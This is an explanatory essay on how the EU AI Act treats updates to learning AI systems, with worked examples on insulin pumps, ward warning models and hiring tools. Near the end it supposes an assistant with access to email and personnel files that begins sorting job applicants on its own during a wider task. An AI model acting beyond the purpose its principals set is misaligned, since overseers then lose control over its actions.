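In the meantime, a manufacturer can use the American and international documents as a template. An FDA authorisation has no legal effect in the EU, but the manufacturer's notified body may already know the format. The manufacturer would have to add material for the AI Act, because the American plan covers safety and effectiveness. For example, it would have to show that each planned change leaves doctors able to supervise the device as Article 14 requires.

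## What criteria could show that a change stays within limits set in advance?

An authorised plan specifies, for both the FDA and the manufacturer, which changes are allowed, but the AI Act sets no criteria for pre-determined changes. This gap matters most for a system that keeps learning, because its provider can usually say how much the system may change but not in what direction.

### Known limits, unknown path

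Suppose the maker of the insulin pump writes in the initial assessment that the dose for any glucose reading will stay within 10% of the assessed baseline, and software in the pump enforces this. Nobody can say which dosing rule a particular wearer's pump will follow in six months, because that depends on her meals, exercise and illnesses. Under Article 3(23), a change that the provider had "foreseen or planned" is not a substantial modification. It is an open question whether the maker foresaw the change in this wearer's dosing rule.

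On a strict reading, the maker did not foresee the change, because foreseeing a change means knowing what it will be. The exception in Article 43(4) uses an even stronger word, "pre-determined". On a lenient reading, the maker foresaw everything that matters, because it assessed the whole range and the pump cannot operate outside it.

The lenient reading fits the Act better. A provider that could describe every future state of its model would have little need for the model to learn, so on the strict reading the exception would cover almost none of the systems it was written for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) also takes the lenient view. On this view, performance changes from learning in use may fall outside the re-assessment rule if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The paper comes from the Centre on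 Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or commented on the series, and companies that update their products often stand to benefit from this reading.

The lenient reading is reasonable for brake pads. A car maker can't predict how fast a driver will wear them down, but it sets a minimum thickness that any mechanic can measure. For a model, no single measurement is enough. The pump could keep every dose within 10% of the baseline but give doses near the upper limit every night, when the wearer is least likely to notice her blood sugar falling. The maker foresaw a single dose that was 10% too high, but perhaps not a month of them. Whether it foresaw the change therefore depends on whether it assessed the effects of staying at the limit as well as reaching it briefly.

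The maker must also be able to tell where the system is. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, make this point about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps with external tools. They distinguish three kinds of change:

- **Anticipated behaviour.** The agent chooses among documented tools or uses what it learned earlier in a session. This is no substantial modification if the provider tested and documented it.
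- **Continuous learning.** The agent's model itself changes after sale. This is a candidate for substantial modification unless the provider foresaw and tested it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent combines tools in ways nobody expected, or builds up a memory that gradually changes what it does. This is the hardest case.

To track such changes, a provider would take regular snapshots, as for the pump, but of the agent's tools, memory and rules. If the agent's behaviour drifted beyond a threshold, the provider would follow a written procedure to decide whether Article 3(23) applies. An agent may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so engineers need the snapshots to replay a case from the same starting point and tell drift from ordinary variation.

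Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot meet the Act's requirements. They wrote in April 2026 that this was already the legal position, but the high-risk rules now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. By the same argument, the pump's maker can claim to have foreseen whatever happens within a 10% limit if software enforces that limit, but not if the maker merely expects the pump to stay within it.

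### Tests from older product law

The AI Act took the idea of substantial modification from older EU product law, for which the European Commission publishes a handbook known as the Blue Guide. Its test for software has three conditions, and all of them must hold before an update turns a product into a new one:

1. The update changes the original functions, type or performance in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee.
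2. The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
3. Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

The Blue Guide is not binding, though Nannini and colleagues note that national authorities rely on it heavily. The AI Act leaves open whether an improvement can be a substantial modification. Under the Blue Guide's second condition, it can be one only if it also brings a new hazard or more risk. Recital 128 describes the Act's concept of substantial modification as being in line with the established one, so a provider could argue that the same holds for AI. The argument is reasonable but could fail, because the test in Article 3(23) is whether compliance is affected, with no mention of risk.

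The rest of the test suits learning systems badly. Nannini and colleagues point out that it was written for firmware updates and patches, which happen at a definite moment. An agent's behaviour can shift without one, and it is unclear whether anyone has made a product available again when the same installed copy has changed. They call this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. The AI Act removes part of it, since the duty to re-assess applies even if the current deployer keeps using the system. But the Act still refers to "a change", and when a pump adjusts itself a thousand times a month, it is not obvious when to ask whether re-assessment is due.

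The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. Prighter's *Recital 39* reproduces the law's explanation of how this applies to software updates. Once the manufacturer makes an update available, it counts as a substantial modification if it either changes the product's purpose in an unforeseen way or increases cybersecurity risk. A security fix that reduces risk and leaves the purpose unchanged is therefore not a substantial modification.

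The European Commission announced its final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). The guidance is not binding and includes 67 practical examples. According to Schnurr, under the draft, manufacturers were to check whether an update of any size opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of a known risk. Adding group chat to a messaging app was not a substantial modification if the manufacturer had assessed its risks at the outset. Adding a small "remember me" option that stored login data on the device was one, because nobody had considered that someone might steal the data.

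Industry worried that ordinary patches would trigger new assessments. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes revisions that, in its view, make this less likely.

Schnurr thinks the AI Act can borrow the Cyber Resilience Act's method but not its thresholds. For the CV-ranking system, the provider would ask whether an update creates a new way of ranking someone wrongly, or makes a known error more likely or more harmful. An engineer who adds a "remember me" option knows that the product now stores login data, but an engineer who retrains a model cannot tell from its parameters which applicants it now misjudges. The provider of a learning system therefore has to answer these questions through measurement.

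### Criteria, layers and lists

Schnurr proposes general criteria for the Commission's missing guidelines on substantial modification. An update is likely to affect compliance if it adds functions that bring new or greater risks, or if it significantly changes how well the system does its task or properties such as bias, robustness or interpretability. The guidelines could back these criteria with numerical thresholds where feasible. Until they do, the assessment depends mostly on how "significantly" is interpreted.

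The proposal also sorts changes by the layer of the system in which they occur. Applied to the CV-ranking system, the layers look like this:

| Layer | Kinds of change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Training on other data, a new architecture, a new type of input | The provider retrains on last year's applications |
| System | New tools or data sources, revised instructions to a language model | The system starts to look up applicants' online profiles |
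| Safeguards | Changed filters or safety thresholds | The provider switches off a filter that hid applicants' names |
| Organisation | Changed human oversight, or a transfer of control between provider and deployer | One recruiter now checks the rankings instead of two |

The table mainly helps reveal gaps in a provider's description. A vendor that pre-determined its quarterly retraining has covered only the first layer. If it also removes the name filter in the same release, the plan does not cover that change, however well the new model performs.

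Finally, the guidelines could list typical changes that do and do not count. Medical-device law already has such lists for software, with a flowchart. Lists are quick to use, but Schnurr's hiring examples show that many ordinary changes would fit neither list. An employer might extend a system assessed for entry-level retail jobs to all its vacancies. It might retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications, with slightly different results for some groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on a settings screen, which would change who gets interviews without changing the code or the training data. The vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one.

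Schnurr doesn't classify these cases, and the answer depends largely on what the provider assessed at the start. The provider can assess a narrow product cheaply and face a new assessment soon, or assess many job types, settings and retraining scenarios at once and keep more freedom later. The broader assessment helps only if the provider tests the whole range, because mentioning "future improvements" in the file would not count as foreseeing a change.

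### When a changed system is still the same system

Re-assessment can also be seen as a question of identity, since the Act treats a substantially modified system as a new one. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, applies a philosophical account of man-made objects. On this account, a system remains the same over time if it keeps the same function, the same "trustworthiness profile" (the requirements it must meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability) and the same trustworthiness level (a summary of how well it meets them).

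His main example is an emergency-department system that sorts patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease brings in more elderly patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds rules to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of what would have changed a patient's priority. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations for different patients become identical, so doctors can no longer use them when they talk to families. The provider insists that it is the same system, but many doctors disagree.

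Ferrario's criterion favours the doctors, unless the provider had pre-determined these changes. The fairness rules and the explanations alter the profile whether or not accuracy changes, which a test based on one performance figure could miss. The case also shows that a plan has to specify who may change the system, because the provider could not have vouched for changes it never saw.

To decide whether the level has changed, Ferrario combines the measurements into one indicator and divides it into plateaus, like the levels in his paper with Hatherley. He argues that monitoring each requirement separately would raise too many alarms, and that a temporary fall in one could be tolerable if the others stay high.

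A combined indicator is open to two objections. First, the AI Act's requirements apply cumulatively, so better explanations cannot make up for accuracy that is no longer appropriate. Second, a boundary treats similar changes very differently. If the middle plateau ran from 80 to 90 points, a system could fall from 89.9 to 80.1 without consequence, but a further loss of 0.2 points would require a new assessment. Separate minimum values for the requirements that protect people, and a limit on how far the score may move, would address both objections. The plateaus would then filter out minor fluctuations.

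### Limits on the process and limits on behaviour

Providers can limit how a system changes or what it does afterwards. Process limits restrict which data the system may learn from, which method it may use, and how much one update may change it. Behaviour limits can set the lowest acceptable accuracy, the largest acceptable gap between groups, the range of inputs and the purpose.

Process limits are quick and easy to check. Software can confirm in seconds that the training code is unchanged and that the data came from an approved hospital, without waiting to learn which patients fell ill. But an approved process can produce a bad model. The CV-ranking provider in the earlier example retrained in the usual way on ordinary applications, and the new version shortlisted too few women.

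Limiting the size of an update does not solve this either. Suppose a model warns doctors about every patient whose risk score exceeds 0.30, and 5% of patients score between 0.29 and 0.31. An update that moves no score by more than 0.01 could change the warning for one patient in 20. Limits on the number of changed parameters are weaker still, since they do little to restrict changes in outputs and make no sense for some kinds of model. Schnurr warns more generally that numerical thresholds should not favour one technology over another.

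Behaviour limits come closer to what the law protects, but they cover only what the provider measures, on the data it uses. For example, a hospital warning model might start to use the fact that a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Its accuracy on old records would rise sharply, because doctors order antibiotics for patients they already suspect are seriously ill. On the ward, the warning would arrive after the doctor had noticed, so the model would pass every accuracy limit but no longer be useful. A process limit that allowed only information recorded before any suspicion would exclude the antibiotic orders.

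The Act regulates both training data (Article 10) and accuracy (Article 15), and good results under one article do not excuse a breach of the other. A plan that sets limits on only one of them therefore does not address both requirements.

### A worked example

Suppose a provider sells a model that warns ward staff when an adult patient is likely to deteriorate, and retrains it every month. Its sensitivity was 85% at the initial assessment. The plan allows each update to lose at most 1 percentage point from the last approved version and at most 3 points in total from the initial 85%. In a group of hospitals with 1,000 deteriorating patients a year, the model would miss 150 of them at 85% sensitivity and 180 at 82%. To justify the 3-point limit, the provider has to defend missing up to 30 more patients a year.

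Now suppose that every update loses 0.8 points:

| Version | Loss in this update | Sensitivity | Total loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 85.0% | – | Assessed |
| Update 1 | 0.8 | 84.2% | 0.8 | Within both limits |
| Update 2 | 0.8 | 83.4% | 1.6 | Within both limits |
| Update 3 | 0.8 | 82.6% | 2.4 | Within both limits |
| Update 4 | 0.8 | 81.8% | 3.2 | Exceeds the total limit |

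Each update meets the per-update limit, but the fourth breaches the plan because it exceeds the total limit. Only 0.6 points of the total allowance remain after the third update, so the total limit is then the stricter of the two. With only a per-update limit, bio-creep (the build-up of small permitted losses) would take the same series to 77% after ten months.

The table treats the sensitivities as known, but a provider can only estimate them. A plan therefore has to say whether a limit applies to the measured loss or to a cautious estimate that allows for chance. Otherwise, two providers with the same written limit could apply very different standards. In a paired test on 3,140 positive cases, with the two versions disagreeing on 4% of them, an update that really loses 0.8 points would pass about 71% of the time if the provider simply compares the measured loss with 1 point. It would pass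 about 8% of the time if the provider must show, with the usual 2.5% error, that the true loss is below 1 point.

Sensitivity is not enough in any case, since a model that warned about every patient would score 100%. A fuller plan might look like this:

| Subject | Limit in the plan | If the limit is breached |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Records from the assessed hospitals, entered before anyone suspected deterioration | The provider does not train on them |
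| Method | Same inputs, model type and training code | New assessment |
| Sensitivity | At most 1 point lost per update and 3 in total | The provider holds the update back |
| False alarms | At most 12% of patients who stay stable (baseline 10%) | The provider holds the update back |
| Subgroups | No age group or sex more than 4 points below its own assessed figure | The provider holds the update back and investigates |
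| Inputs | Adults on general wards, with at most 5% of patients outside the tested range of values | Staff see a warning, and the provider retests |
| Rollback | Hospitals can return to the last approved version within an hour | No release until this works |
| Human sign-off | A named clinician decides on any update that takes the total loss above 2 points | No release without a decision |

The sign-off rule would bring in the clinician at the third update, before the breach. Because the rule rarely requires her attention, she is more likely to read the report. She would see that performance had fallen in three updates in a row and could ask why, which neither numerical limit would prompt her to do.

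To rely on rollback, the provider has to keep testing the last approved version on current cases. If patients have changed since that version was approved, it may now perform worse than the update it is meant to replace.

The plan can now classify four changes:

| Change | Process limits | Behaviour limits | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains on the latest twelve months from the same hospitals, and sensitivity falls by 0.4 points | Met | Met | Within the plan |
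| The provider adds doctors' written notes as an input, and sensitivity rises to 88% | Breached | Met | Very probably needs a new assessment |
| A hospital raises the alarm threshold on the settings screen, and sensitivity falls to 79% | Met | Breached | Outside the plan |
| A hospital uses the unchanged model on a children's ward | Met | Breached (inputs and purpose) | Needs a new assessment |

Adding the notes is the hardest case, because patients benefit. But free text brings privacy and security risks that the assessment did not cover, and the provider has not shown how well the model handles abbreviations or copied passages. The provider could have tested a version with notes at the start and included the change in its plan.

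A change made through the settings screen is the easiest to overlook, because no engineer has released anything and the hospital only wanted fewer false alarms. The provider could have prevented the problem by assessing a range of thresholds and locking the screen to that range. The hospital should restore the old setting. If it keeps the new one and the change counts as a substantial modification, the hospital becomes the provider under Article 25.

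The model on the children's ward is unchanged, but the provider assessed it for adults, and the Act defines the intended purpose as including the context and conditions of use. Schnurr considers the threshold ambiguous where a use expands within one listed category, such as from some job vacancies to others. Here the input limit excludes the new use without a debate about purpose, because children's normal pulse and breathing rates differ from those of adults.

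A limit per update can't be applied to a model that learns continuously on the ward, because it has no separate updates. The provider could instead limit the rate of change, for example to 1 point a month, and check the total change at the same intervals.

### Small changes that add up

A limit on the total change in sensitivity doesn't catch every change that adds up over time. Over two years a provider might move the warning to another part of the screen, shorten its wording, change its colour and merge it with other alerts. Each step is trivial, but together they may cause nurses to stop noticing the warning, and no accuracy test would detect this.

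For such cases, Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing, as a backstop, whether a series of small updates has together become a substantial modification. Apart from this review, routine updates would stay outside the re-assessment rule, so that providers do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new procedure. Schnurr adds that the Commission should weigh the backstop against the extra burden, but does not estimate that burden.

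For the warning model, testing is a small part of the work. The monthly tests described above use about 37,700 positive cases a year. Suppose that after a year the current version disagrees with the baseline on 10% of positive cases. If it is as good as the baseline, a paired test needs about 870 cases to rule out a loss of 3 points. If it has already lost 1.5 points, the test needs about 3,500. Most of the work would be reading a year of change records, watching nurses use the current screen, and going through the list of risks again. The provider also has to keep the baseline in working order, including the old software it depends on.

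A fixed yearly review would suit a model that changes monthly, but a provider that releases daily could make 365 changes before the first review. The plan could instead require a review after twelve months or a set number of updates, whichever comes first. Under internal control, the provider would conduct the review itself and would have an incentive to find that nothing substantial had changed. The review would be a stronger safeguard if the provider had to send the result to the market surveillance authority, a step Schnurr doesn't propose.

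### Systems that feed one another

Limits on one system can fail when another depends on it. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors:

- System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery.
- System B advises on anaesthetic doses and takes A's estimate into account.
- System C watches patients on the ward afterwards. It raises the alarm sooner for those whom A classed as high-risk, and later for the rest, to spare staff false alarms.
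- System D helps to allocate beds and plan discharges, partly from C's results.

A's vendor then retrains its model on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The change is within A's plan, but the vendors tested B and C with A's old scores. If A used to class 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now classes 240 that way, C will wait longer before it raises the alarm for the other 60. These patients may well be healthier than A's old version suggested, but still frailer than the low-risk patients for whom C's vendor chose the later alarm. C can get worse without anyone changing it, and D passes the error on to discharge decisions, even though none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification.

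If the warning model in the worked example were system C, the limit per update would never apply, because there was no update. The total limit would catch the loss only if the provider tested the model at regular intervals, whether or not it had changed. The input limit might also miss the change, because C has always received the value "low-risk", even though that value now describes a different kind of patient.

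A's plan therefore needs a limit on how much a change to A can affect the other models. The plan could require the vendor to tell the hospital before releasing an update that would change the risk class of more than 2% of patients. In the example, 6% would change class. The hospital can then run C on both the old and the new scores for a few weeks and compare the alarms. Only the hospital sees the whole chain, although it has the least access to the models.

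Article 25(4) of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and assistance it needs. That would work if C's vendor had bought A as a component. But in Schnurr's example the hospital connected separate products, and the Act has few rules on how the companies in such a chain should notify one another of changes. Until the Commission's guidelines address this, hospitals would do well to require such notice in their purchase contracts.

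### Systems without an assessed baseline

All these limits are relative to a version that passed an assessment, but a general-purpose assistant based on a large language model has usually never been assessed. Schnurr describes a company that licenses such an assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff still rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and sometimes to compare candidates' skills. At a university, teachers use it to draft exam questions and model answers, then mark the exams by hand. Neither organisation decided to buy a high-risk system, and it is unclear whether either use is close enough to hiring or grading to make the assistant one. If the threshold for high-risk use is low, thousands of ordinary employers would become providers.

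The position is clearer when a company builds an applicant-ranking tool on the assistant, because the company then becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to assess it, which creates a baseline. But the company doesn't control the underlying language model, and when the supplier replaces that model, every figure in the assessment may immediately be out of date. The company can reduce this risk by contracting for a fixed model version and running its full set of tests before it moves to another. Its plan could pre-determine such a replacement only by fixing the tests that the new model must pass, since nobody can describe a model that doesn't exist yet.

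For an assistant that nobody has assessed, limits on what it is used for are more practical than limits on its accuracy. An employer could block requests to rank or score applicants and check a sample of the logs for attempts to get round the block. The employer could also test how well the assistant summarises 200 of the employer's own CVs when it is introduced, and repeat the test after each new version. Repeating the test would show whether the assistant had become worse, but it would not be a conformity assessment and could not support the exception in Article 43(4).

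Even limits on a system's intended purpose are hard to apply to agents. An assistant with access to a company's email, calendar and personnel files might sort job applicants on its own as part of a wider task, such as filling a vacancy quickly. Schnurr observes that the Act's rule on changed purposes assumes that someone has decided on the new purpose. The snapshots that Nannini and colleagues recommend would at least show when the agent began sorting applicants. A narrower solution is to give the agent no access to job applications, which replaces an uncertain limit on its behaviour with one the company can enforce.

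### Thresholds that providers can game or outgrow

Critics of numerical limits say that providers will focus on meeting the number. Our warning-model provider could do this in three ways, and its documentation would still look in order. It could choose a total limit of 10 points instead of 3, and so never breach it. It could drop difficult patients from the test cases because their records are incomplete. If the plan limits each update but not the total, it could split one large change into five.

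Providers can game vague rules too. Ferrario expects them to exploit loosely specified requirements to avoid the cost of re-assessment, and recommends standard reporting so that authorities can compare providers. An inspector can at least ask why one provider set a limit of 10 when a competitor chose 3, but has nothing to compare if the file says only that "performance remains appropriate". The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to have someone other than the provider examine the limits and choose some of the test cases, rather than to do without limits.

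The complaint that thresholds go out of date is harder to answer. Schnurr warns that rigid criteria in official guidelines may quickly become outdated as technology and the market change. Ferrario goes further and calls it "practically untenable" to anticipate and assess every permissible change to a high-risk system, above all for generative AI. A floor of 82% may be reasonable when doctors without software notice 70% of deteriorating patients in time. If rival products reach 93% three years later, a model at 82% still passes, although it misses more patients than its rivals do. A sound model could also breach its limit simply because a hospital begins to treat more severely ill patients, whose deterioration is harder to predict.

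The Commission could avoid part of this problem by specifying which limits a plan must contain and letting each provider set the values. A provider could then give a reason and a review date for each value. For the warning model, the reason would be that the hospitals were prepared to accept 30 additional missed patients a year. If that reason no longer holds, the limit can no longer be considered appropriate, even if no version of the model has breached it.

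A provider could tighten a limit at any time without harming anyone, but loosening one should require a new conformity assessment, modelled on the FDA's rule for changes to a plan. This requirement is weak under internal control, because the provider would approve its own looser limit.
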